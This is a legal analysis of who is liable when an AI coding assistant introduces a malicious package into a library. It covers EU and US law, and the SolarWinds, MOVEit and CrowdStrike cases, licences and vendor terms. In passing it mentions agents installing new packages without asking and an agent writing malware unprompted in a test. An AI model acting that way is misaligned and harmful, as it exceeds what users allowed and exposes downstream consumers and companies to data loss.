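The Cyber Resilience Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) makes much of this advice legally binding on companies that sell software in the EU. It applies to "manufacturers", meaning businesses that market software or connected devices under their own name. An assistant that runs on a developer's computer and a downstream company's program that contains the library are both products under the act. A business that only uses the library internally has no duties as a manufacturer.

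Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, expressly including open-source components that nobody sells, do not compromise the product's security. The recitals suggest checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it. According to Sorena's summary of the European Commission's guidance, the depth of testing depends on the component's role and risk. A package that an assistant picked is a third-party component like any other. Code that the assistant wrote itself is better seen as the manufacturer's own, so the manufacturer cannot blame a supplier for it.

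Manufacturers must also draw up an SBOM and ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The SBOM need only cover top-level dependencies, the components that the product uses directly. In the running example, the product depends on the library, which depends on the malicious package, so an SBOM that met this minimum could leave that package out.

Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, when the EU's reporting platform opened, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, including those that have put malicious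 code into a product or could do so, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

The Cline release happened seven months before these rules applied, but a similar event today would very probably trigger them. The reporting period begins only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so a reporting duty would not have shortened the six days before outsiders raised the alarm in the Amazon Q case.

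The rest of the act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). Products already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless they are substantially modified later, but the reporting duty covers older products too. Breaches of the main security and reporting duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article on fines also takes effect only in December 2027, so a manufacturer that fails to report an incident today apparently cannot yet be fined under the act. Many firms are not ready for the law. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with it.

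Fines go to the state rather than the victims, but consumers can use a breach in a product liability claim. The new directive presumes a product defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage they suffered. The forty companies would have to rely on national law. Germany, for instance, allows damages for breach of a statute that protects individuals, but its courts have not yet decided whether the Cyber Resilience Act is such a statute.

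### The American framework

The closest American equivalent is the Secure Software Development Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, issued the current version in 2022. The framework recommends that producers protect their code from tampering, check the components they acquire, review code for flaws, choose secure default settings and respond to vulnerabilities. It is voluntary, and because it describes results more than methods, two companies can follow it and do quite different things.

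From 2022, federal policy required companies selling software to the government to sign a statement, called an attestation, that they followed the framework's main practices. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a plan to make suppliers submit evidence too, but President Trump cancelled it in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general attestation requirement. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and may still ask for an attestation or an SBOM.

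A claimant can still show the framework to a jury as evidence of what careful companies do. It would be a weak defense to say that the government no longer insists on it, because the budget office dropped a uniform paperwork requirement and did not call the underlying practices unreasonable.

### If everyone merges after a glance

Suppose the developer in the running example glanced at the assistant's change, saw nothing odd and submitted it. When the consumers sue, the developer's lawyer argues that everyone reviews changes that way.

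A lawyer who argues that developers customarily only glance at AI-generated code would first have to prove it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the volume of code, but 52% said they carefully review most or all of it. Respondents may overstate their care, and a pull request's author may read the code without leaving any trace on GitHub, so the evidence for such a custom is suggestive at best.

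Even a proven industry custom would not excuse the developer under ordinary negligence, because a jury could find the whole trade careless, as the court did in *The T.J. Hooper*. The developer's better argument is that closer reading would have been slow and probably useless, given how few people catch sabotage. This argument is much stronger for a few malicious lines hidden in a large change than for a new package, since checking a package's age and users takes a minute and little skill.

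If courts treated programmers as professionals, custom would count for much more, and the developer might win. But the relevant custom would be what competent programmers accept as good practice, which may be stricter than what they do when busy. Professional judgment is supposed to justify this protection, so it would be odd for programmers to gain it just as they stopped exercising that judgment.

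Evidence that everyone merges code after a glance might excuse the developer, but it would hurt the tool vendor, which would then have had every reason to expect that nobody would catch a bad package. A downstream company that installs every update automatically could also argue that its practice is customary, but in the EU that argument will become much weaker once the due-diligence duty applies.

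This applies only if a check would have found something. If the package had a year of harmless releases and thousands of users before it turned malicious, looking it up would have raised no concerns, and a developer who looked it up would probably have taken reasonable care.

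## Causation and recoverable loss in software supply-chain attacks

A claimant who proves carelessness must also prove causation and a recoverable loss. In the running example, causation is difficult but often possible to prove. The rules on loss are the bigger obstacle, because many courts would reject most of the forty companies' $9 million claim under them, even if the defendant was plainly at fault.

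### Whether care would have prevented the harm

A claimant must first prove factual cause, which usually means showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor sent home a night watchman who had been vomiting since drinking some tea, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been careless, but the hospital was not liable to the man's widow because treatment would almost certainly have come too late to save him.

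One loss can have many factual causes. The malicious package in the running example would not have reached the forty companies if the assistant had left it out, the developer had rejected it, or the maintainer had refused the change. Each failure can be a factual cause of the whole loss, so no one avoids liability merely by showing that someone else also made a mistake.

The test is harder to apply when the carelessness is a failure to check, because the court must decide what a check would have found. A developer who submits the assistant's change without reading it is careless whichever package it contains. If the package was newly registered, looking it up would probably have exposed it, so the omission helped cause the harm. If the package had built up a good reputation before it turned malicious, the developer is not liable, for the same reason the hospital was not. This also applies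 to a tool vendor whose assistant never checks a package's age.

The malicious code may instead be in the change itself. An American claimant then has to show that a proper review would more likely than not have caught it. The low detection rate in *Coding With "Enemy"* does not rule this out, because it is better evidence of what people usually do than of what a careful reviewer would find. The claimant would need an expert to explain why this particular code was recognisable as malicious.

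### Intervening crimes

If factual cause were enough, people would be liable for very remote consequences, so courts also require proximate cause, meaning a close enough connection between the carelessness and the harm. Many American courts ask whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Handing a child a loaded gun is careless because the child might shoot somebody. If the child instead drops the gun and breaks a friend's toe, the person who handed it over is not liable under this test.

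Courts used to hold almost automatically that a third party's deliberate crime broke the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. In a 1910 case before Kentucky's highest court, a railroad had spilled gasoline in a street, and a man struck a match and caused an explosion. The court held that the railroad could be liable if he had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had meant to set the gasoline on fire.

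Courts have since made a broad exception for crimes that the defendant should have guarded against. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers stole chemicals from an unsecured school laboratory, and an eight-year-old who found them suffered burns. New York's highest court upheld the school's liability because it had a duty to lock the chemicals away to prevent such thefts.

This exception should cover most malicious packages. An assistant needs to check a package's history mainly because criminals publish harmful packages, so a vendor that left out the check can hardly use the crime as an excuse. The defence is stronger when nobody had described that kind of attack before. And if an agent writes malware unprompted, as in the AISI test, the defendant may have no criminal to blame.

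A vendor would also blame the developer and the maintainer for letting the package through. Later carelessness does not usually break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable, and hasty approval of an agent's work plainly is. The vendor would have a much better defence if the developer recognised the package as malicious and submitted it anyway. American juries normally decide such questions, so the outcome is hard to predict.

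The EU rule for defective products is simpler. Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) prevents a court from reducing a manufacturer's liability because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A consumer therefore has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect was a cause of the damage, not that the manufacturer should have foreseen the crime. "Omission" also covers a developer's or maintainer's failure to notice the package.

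The victim's own negligence can still reduce the award. Recital 55 mentions a person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented or limited the damage. A manufacturer might make the same argument about a consumer who kept no back-up. The recital does not mention back-ups, and a court might treat not keeping one as ordinary behaviour because so many people don't.

### Proving that the assistant wrote it

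Since many agents leave no trace in a project's history, a claimant may need other evidence that an assistant wrote the malicious line. A classifier like the one behind *Who is using AI to code?* can estimate how much of a large body of code came from AI, because its errors partly cancel out over thousands of functions, but it is less reliable for the single line a court would have to attribute.

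The best evidence is usually the record of the coding session, with the developer's requests, the assistant's replies and the commands it ran. This record may be on the developer's laptop or the vendor's server. A made-up package name is also a useful clue, since few people would invent the same one. If the model is still available, an expert could give it the developer's request many times and count how often the name appears. But different models sometimes make up the same name, so the name alone may not identify the vendor.

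A consumer who sues the downstream company needs to show only that its software contained the malicious package. When the defendant is the tool vendor or the model provider, it also matters who wrote the line that introduced the package.

A claimant who cannot identify the assistant might try to sue several vendors at once, relying on two decisions of California's highest court. In 1948, after two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man and probably only one of them hit him in the eye, the court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. In 1980, it let women harmed before birth by the drug DES recover damages from its main manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Neither precedent is likely to help here, because both hunters had been careless toward the victim and the drug companies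 had all sold the same drug, whereas assistants differ in how they check packages. The developer also usually knows which assistant was in use.

Claimants in American courts have a good chance of getting the session record. Once a suit survives the first attempt to dismiss it, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders. The law professor Anat Lior argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts don't always need to understand how an AI system works internally. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that fact alone.

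Lior's reasoning works well if the session record shows an agent installing a three-day-old package without asking, but less well if there is no record. Nobody may then know whether an assistant was involved in the code, whereas everybody can see which car ran a light. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, not just a malfunction.

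Courts in much of continental Europe order far less disclosure than American courts, so the directive's rules on evidence are a bigger change there. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence that the defendant has. Recital 42 extends this to new documents the defendant must compile from existing material, and a court may require the evidence in an easily understood form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, the court must be able to protect trade secrets, and the defendant can ask for evidence in return.

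The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 helps with the defect and the link. A court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
2. The product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage. Recital 46 includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation.
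3. An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. Under Recital 47, courts judge what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases.

A separate presumption applies when complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), an official summary, describes this presumption as optional for courts, but Article 10 requires it when the conditions are met. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of complexity, and under it the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all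 these presumptions.

The consumers in the running example would have a strong case on causation if they had a session record. If installing packages unchecked makes an agent defective, a malicious package that deletes files is a typical result of that defect. Without the record, the presumptions would help much less, because many different software defects can lead to lost files. The consumers would still need some evidence that this vendor's assistant was a likely source.

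The disclosure duty also has gaps. Under recital 43, the directive does not set rules for disclosure before a lawsuit or by third parties. If the consumers sue only the downstream company, national law decides whether they can obtain records from the vendor or the developer. A vendor that routinely deletes session records may have nothing to disclose, so the directive could encourage deletion unless another law requires vendors to keep those records. Consumers at least have time to investigate, because the three-year limitation period begins only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and a company that could be liable for it.

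### Financial loss in American law

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. American courts generally refuse to award compensation for it when the defendant was merely careless and had no contract with the claimant. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved away for months and local businesses lost their customers. California's highest court held in 2019 that the businesses could not sue the gas company for negligence, because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage.

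The main justification for the rule is the fear of unlimited liability. In 1931 the judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A bad change to a popular software library can create that kind of exposure, since it can interrupt thousands of businesses and then their customers' businesses too. Defenders of the rule add that companies can protect themselves through insurance and contracts. Insurance is a reasonable suggestion, but a company that downloads a free library has no supplier to negotiate a contract with.

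Courts can define recoverable loss narrowly. In a well-known English case from 1973, contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 profit it would have made on four more batches if the power had stayed on. The contractors had foreseeably caused all these losses, but only the first two involved damaged property.

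For the forty companies, much therefore depends on whether a wiped server counts as damaged property. American judges have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that computers that lost their programming in a power failure had suffered physical damage, although the hardware still worked. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property, in a case about an AOL program that allegedly crashed customers' computers. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles the question for negligence.

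If a court followed the Arizona decision, a company could claim the cost of restoring its wiped servers and of the resulting downtime. It probably still could not claim for healthy servers it had switched off as a precaution, which resemble the batches that never went into the furnace.

The rule does not usually bar claims for fraud and other intentional wrongs, or claims under statutes that compensate financial loss. People who carelessly supply information in the course of business may also be liable to those they knew would rely on it. Some states allow a negligence claim if the defendant could have identified the likely victims in advance. New Jersey's highest court allowed such a claim in 1985 by an airline that had to leave its terminal because of a chemical leak from a nearby railroad yard.

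Two cases about stolen card data come closest to the running example. After hackers stole card numbers from the retailer TJX, banks sued for losses that included the cost of replacing cards. In 2009, a federal appeals court applying Massachusetts law held that the economic loss rule barred their negligence claim. In 2013, another federal appeals court, applying New Jersey law, let banks pursue a similar claim against Heartland, a payment processor. It reasoned that Heartland could have foreseen which banks would suffer losses and that those banks might otherwise have no remedy.

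The forty companies could also argue that they have no other remedy, but anyone can install an open-source library, and neither the vendor nor the developer has a list of those who do. In most states, the companies probably could not recover losses that do not result from property damage.

### What the EU directive compensates

The consumers in the running example lost personal files, which Article 6 of the directive expressly covers. They can claim the cost of recovering or restoring the files. Under recital 20, a person who can restore the files from a free back-up has suffered no financial loss. National law determines whether the others can also claim for distress over lost family photographs.

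The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and under recital 22 this applies even if the owner also uses the data privately. The rule for physical property is more generous because it excludes only property used exclusively for work. If malware destroyed a freelance photographer's laptop that was also the family computer, the photographer could claim for the laptop but not for clients' pictures stored on it. Recital 22 justifies the stricter rule for data by citing the risk of an excessive number of lawsuits.

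The directive leaves a larger gap for stolen data. If the package had copied the consumers' files instead of deleting them, the directive would not compensate them for the leak, and they would have to rely on data protection law. Many victims of malicious packages are in this position, because attackers often want to steal passwords more than to destroy anything. The directive also does not cover the defective product itself, such as the price of the infected program.

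The directive therefore covers at most the consumers' $1 million, and less if some of the lost files were also used for work. The consumers would be worse off under the 1985 directive, which still governs products already on the market. Its application to software and data is uncertain, and the average $500 claim would fall below its €500 threshold for property damage at recent exchange rates. The new directive has no threshold, but few people would go to court alone over $500. Where consumer organisations can bring representative actions, one could sue on behalf of many victims.

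The companies cannot claim their $9 million under the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it. Recital 24 also rules out pure economic loss as a ground for liability, so a self-employed person who lost only a week's income could not recover it either. The directive leaves other national claims intact, so a company that bought software containing the library may have a contract claim against the seller. In tort, the same company could win in France and lose in Germany. Germany's general negligence rule protects property but not wealth as such, although some German courts have treated deleting data as property damage. French law has no general bar on pure economic loss and allows recovery if fault directly caused the loss and the loss is certain.

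### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds attack closely resembles the running example in how the malicious code reached its victims. According to CRN's *SEC Drops Remaining Claims Against SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack*, hackers linked to Russia's SVR intelligence service implanted malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion network-monitoring software in 2020. Customers received it through ordinary updates.

The best-known claims came from investors and a regulator rather than those customers. Shareholders sued SolarWinds in Texas for misleading them about its security, and the company agreed in 2022 to settle for $26 million. A securities claim avoids the economic loss rule because securities law exists to compensate financial loss. To prove causation, an investor has to connect a fall in the share price to a misleading statement, but does not have to show that better security would have stopped the hackers.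 No American court appears to have ordered SolarWinds to compensate a customer.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC accused them of fraud for playing down the risks before the breach, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, leaving mainly claims about a security statement on the company's website.

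The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, describes what remained of the SEC's case as hard to prove. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers and published it nearly a year before it sold shares to the public, and Brown had not drafted it. The two sides reached a provisional settlement in July 2025, but the SEC permanently dropped the case on 20 November, before any trial had tested its theory. It did so "in the exercise of its discretion", according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025).

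### MOVEit

In May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p began exploiting a vulnerability in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool made by Progress Software, to steal data from the organisations that used it. Nobody had planted malicious code in the product beforehand. People whose data the group stole sued both Progress and the organisations that had held their data, and a federal judge in Massachusetts, Allison Burroughs, is handling the suits together.

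In July 2025 Burroughs narrowed the litigation but let negligence and several other claims proceed against Progress and four groups of companies chosen as test cases (Grande, *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame*, 2025). *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), by Hagens Berman, a law firm for the claimants, quotes her finding that they had plausibly claimed that direct users of the tool failed to take reasonable measures to protect the data. Both sides then began gathering evidence.

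That ruling helps the consumers in the running example, because the criminals' part in the theft did not end the negligence claims at this early stage, even against companies that had only used somebody else's software. It helps the forty companies less, because they have only business losses, whereas people whose personal data was stolen can point to lost privacy and the risk of identity theft.

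In February 2026 some of the claims failed on causation. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026) reports that Burroughs dismissed the suits filed before 15 August 2023, when Cl0p first published data from the system. The claimants in these suits, which included cases against a credit union and an insurer, had sued within three months of the attack and could not plausibly connect any harm to the breach.

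Several companies that used MOVEit have settled, as listed in Law360's *IN RE*. Cadence Bank agreed to pay $5.25 million in December 2025, and a Nebraska bank agreed to pay $2.4 million in March 2026. In April 2026, Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or about $13 each before legal costs. The settlements don't establish whether any of these companies was negligent, and no court appears to have decided yet whether MOVEit's maker, Progress, was.

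### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update for its Falcon software, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. The outage was an error rather than an attack, so there was no criminal to break the chain of causation, and the source of the update was known. This makes the litigation a good test of the rules on loss.

Airline passengers brought a proposed class action against CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. *Del Rio vs CrowdStrike Order Dismissing Complaint* summarises their allegations that the crashes disabled the systems airlines used to calculate aircraft weight, check in customers and answer calls. The lead claimant sought compensation for costs such as new flights and Uber rides. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025. In a press release, CrowdStrike quoted the reason, which was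 that federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services, even if the passengers sue a software company instead of an airline.

An appeals panel also rejected the passengers' case. In June 2026 the passengers asked the full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). The trial judge's reason is specific to airlines, so it would not bar a claim by a consumer who had lost files to a malicious package. The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been careless.

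CrowdStrike's investors alleged that the company had made misleading statements, much as SolarWinds' shareholders had, but a federal judge dismissed their suit in January 2026. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report, states that the investors did not appeal and that the judgment is final. Investors bringing such claims cannot recover for a fall in the share price after a software disaster unless a misleading statement caused the loss.

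Delta Air Lines has the largest known claim. It cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its losses at $550 million in revenue and extra costs, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to 2LT, an Australian radio station. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court. Its legal claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and strict liability for a defective product.

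In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower fraud claim, against CrowdStrike, as The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. To establish factual cause, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update without its knowledge or consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

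Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge dismissed the product liability and deceptive-practices claims. Fraud and trespass are intentional wrongs, which usually fall outside the economic loss rule. Claims of that kind would be of little use to the forty companies, because their complaint is that somebody failed to notice a malicious package.

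The ruling only allowed Delta to try to prove these claims, and the parties were still exchanging evidence in March 2026. Delta may have trouble proving that CrowdStrike caused all $500 million. Other airlines recovered faster, which suggests that something in Delta's own systems or response prolonged the disruption. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to find the case weak or to cap damages at a few million dollars.

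Delta's passengers have sued Delta itself, alleging that it wrongly refused full refunds. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge revived some of the claims the court had earlier dismissed. These passengers have a contract with Delta, so they can claim a refund without having to show that a careless stranger is liable for their financial loss. A consumer in the running example who bought software from a downstream company could sue that company in the same way.

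Many losses from the outage may never lead to a court decision. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike disclosed settlement offers to some customers, called the total immaterial and said it expects insurance to cover all of it. United Airlines is in a dispute with its cyber insurer, which refuses to pay because it believes third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

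## Licence disclaimers, vendor terms and indemnities

In the running example, the library's authors tried to limit their liability in the licence, the tool vendor in its terms of service, and the model provider in its contract with the vendor. These documents usually determine who bears the loss between the parties that agreed to them, but they often give little protection against claims from anyone else.

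### Three open-source licences

The MIT licence, one of the most common, ends with a disclaimer. The authors supply the software "as is", without any warranty (an enforceable promise about quality), and accept no liability in contract, tort or otherwise. The disclaimer has no exceptions, even for deliberate harm. It protects only "authors or copyright holders", which includes a developer who contributed code and a maintainer who wrote some of the library, but not a site that merely hosts the code. It probably doesn't protect the tool vendor either, since the leading vendors assign any rights in the assistant's output to the customer.

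Under Apache 2.0, contributors are not liable to the licensee unless the law requires it, and the licence gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples. A company that redistributes the software with its own warranty must protect the contributors against any claim they face because of that warranty. A business that promised its customers a secure product could therefore end up owing money to the contributors.

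Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) puts the entire risk on the user, including the cost of repairs. Its disclaimer also protects anyone who passes the program on under the licence, so a code host could rely on it. Where local law does not allow the disclaimer, courts should, under the licence, apply the local rule closest to a complete waiver. But under section 9, nobody has to accept the licence just to receive or run the program, so a company that only runs a GPL program can argue that it never agreed to the disclaimer.

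### Responsibility for what the assistant writes

The leading vendors make the customer responsible for the assistant's output. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave business customers to decide whether output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 makes the customer solely responsible for all use of output. Under GitHub's terms for subscriptions bought before 5 March 2026, customers retain all responsibility for Copilot suggestions they include in their code. *Customer Responsibility for All Code*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes the clause. GitHub's *Customer Terms* list a separate document for newer subscriptions.

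Vendors apply stricter terms to agents, so they disclaim the most liability where a person is least likely to notice a malicious package. Anysphere makes the assistant Cursor, which its website now calls Grok Build. Under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for businesses, a customer that lets the assistant run code without review assumes all the risk, expressly including data loss and security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for supervising its agentic features and for the actions those features take.

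Anysphere warrants that it will use commercially reasonable efforts, in line with industry standards, to prevent the transmission of malicious code through its service. The next clause disclaims any warranty that suggestions are free of harmful code. The two clauses are compatible because Anysphere promises only effort, not a result. The warranty would clearly cover a tampered Cursor update. A package that Cursor's agent fetched from npm is a harder case, because Anysphere could argue that the code came from the registry and was never transmitted by its service. A customer could answer that the agent ran the install command. If other vendors check a package's age before installing it, that would also help show what the industry standard is.

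### Indemnities

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere all give one to business customers, but only for claims that the service or its output infringes somebody's intellectual property, such as copyright. None covers a claim that the assistant introduced malicious code. In its clause on code generation, OpenAI warns only that the code may be subject to other people's licences.

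GitHub's position is similar. The older Copilot terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot* extend any defence against third-party claims in the customer's main agreement to Copilot's suggestions. GitHub and its parent Microsoft normally offer a defence for intellectual property claims, and it can be generous within that field. GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) announced that the indemnity would also cover preview features for large customers, without the usual cap, but it added nothing for individual users.

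Vendors can accept unlimited liability for a risk that they understand and large customers care about. When these tools appeared, corporate lawyers worried mainly about copyright. Security harm is also harder to price than copyright infringement, because one bad package can reach thousands of companies.

Even the copyright protection covers less shared code than it appears to. OpenAI's indemnity for output excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products, and Anthropic has similar exclusions. A change to an open-source library is almost always combined with code from other sources.

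### Caps, and how consumers fare

Developers who subscribe as individuals get no indemnity under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, Anysphere's *Terms of Service* or OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). The US version of Anthropic's terms requires users to indemnify Anthropic, including for claims about products they develop with its services. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

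European law leaves vendors less freedom to limit their liability. In the UK, Anthropic does not limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and accepts responsibility for foreseeable loss up to a cap. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises consumers reasonable skill and care and sets no fixed cap on its liability to them. An addendum caps its liability to anyone who uses the service for business.

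| Customer | Most the vendor will pay | Exceptions written into the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Previous 12 months' fees | Indemnities |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Previous 12 months' fees | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Anthropic, US individuals | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None specific |
| Anysphere, individuals | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None specific |
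| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None specific |
| Anthropic, UK individuals | Six months' payments or £100, whichever is greater | Death or injury by negligence, fraud, anything the law forbids excluding |
| OpenAI, European consumers | No fixed sum | Not applicable |

OpenAI has since issued business terms dated 1 January 2026, and the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives the same 12-month cap. Anthropic's business cap expressly applies to negligence and strict product liability. Both companies exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, so a customer may recover less than the cap.

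Which terms apply depends on what the developer was doing. The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* defines a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or business. A nurse who maintains a software library at weekends would be a consumer, but a programmer who fixes the same library for an employer would not. Few people notice such distinctions when they sign up. Shaaban, Luccioni and Birhane (2026), who studied the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective, cite earlier research showing that users do not really understand the terms they accept.

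### Victims who never agreed

A software supplier can decline to give a warranty without anyone's consent, and then nobody has a warranty to enforce. The right to sue for negligence does not depend on a warranty, so a supplier who wants to remove that right normally needs the victim's agreement.

The consumers in the running example have made no such agreement with the developer, the maintainer or the tool vendor, and may not know that the library exists. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a man bought a car for his wife, and she crashed it ten days after delivery when the steering apparently failed. The sales contract limited the buyer's remedy to replacement parts. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the limit and let the wife sue, although she had signed nothing. The result is the same under German law, but the reasoning is more direct, since two parties cannot make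 a contract that burdens a third.

The forty companies are in a weaker position against the authors. They installed the library themselves, and a company that copies an MIT-licensed library into its own product needs the licence to do so. It can hardly rely on the licence's permission and reject the disclaimer printed below it. A company that only ran the library has a better argument against the disclaimer, especially under the GPL. A court might still find that any business that downloads free software marked "as is" has accepted the ordinary risk of bugs, but it is more doubtful that the business has also accepted the risk of malware.

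None of this protects the tool vendor from claims by the forty companies. The library's licence does not cover the vendor, and the vendor's own terms bind only its customers. Some of the forty probably subscribe to the same assistant, and the vendor would cite the liability cap in their agreements. But that cap applies to damages "related to" the customer's own agreement, which is a poor fit for a loss caused by somebody else's use of the assistant. The main obstacle to the companies' claims against the vendor is the rule against recovering pure economic loss, not any contract.

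### Gross negligence and deliberate harm in American law

American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses. Mortenson, a construction company, used bidding software that had a bug and won a job with a bid about $1.95 million lower than it had intended. The software's licence limited recovery to the licence fee. In 2000, Washington state's highest court enforced that limit, even though the maker had already sent a corrected version to some other customers.

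In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a clause excluding liability, or limiting it to a nominal sum, does not protect a company that was grossly negligent. The case concerned a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper. An alarm company had allegedly ignored signals from the building because its dispatcher misunderstood a call.

California law matters more here because Anthropic and OpenAI choose it for most American customers. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code invalidates contracts that excuse a person's own fraud or wilful injury to others. In 2025 the state's highest court, in a dispute between a barbecue-sauce company and its manufacturer, held that the section also invalidates clauses that merely limit damages for wilful injury. The same court refused in 2007 to enforce a release from gross negligence after a girl drowned at a city-run summer camp. It is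 less settled whether that decision also defeats a cap in a software contract between two companies. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement already excludes gross negligence from its cap, so customers under that agreement would not need to rely on the decision.

Gross negligence means an extreme departure from ordinary care. A vendor whose agent lacks a package check has probably been only ordinarily careless, so the liability cap would still apply. A vendor that left a flaw unfixed for five weeks after a researcher privately warned it, as Cline reportedly did, would be more likely to lose the cap. Delta claims that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, which could likewise lift the cap on damages if proven.

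In the United States, under the 1998 Restatement, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat a product liability claim for personal injury, but lost files are not a personal injury. A consumer who clicked to accept the downstream company's terms may have to persuade a judge that their liability limit is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce.

### German law and the potato pulp

German law is much stricter. A party cannot exclude liability in advance for its own deliberate acts, even in a negotiated contract. In standard terms, which include open-source licences, section 309 of the Civil Code also forbids excluding or limiting liability for gross negligence, and for injury to life, body or health caused by any negligence. The section protects consumers directly, and the courts apply much the same limits to contracts between businesses.

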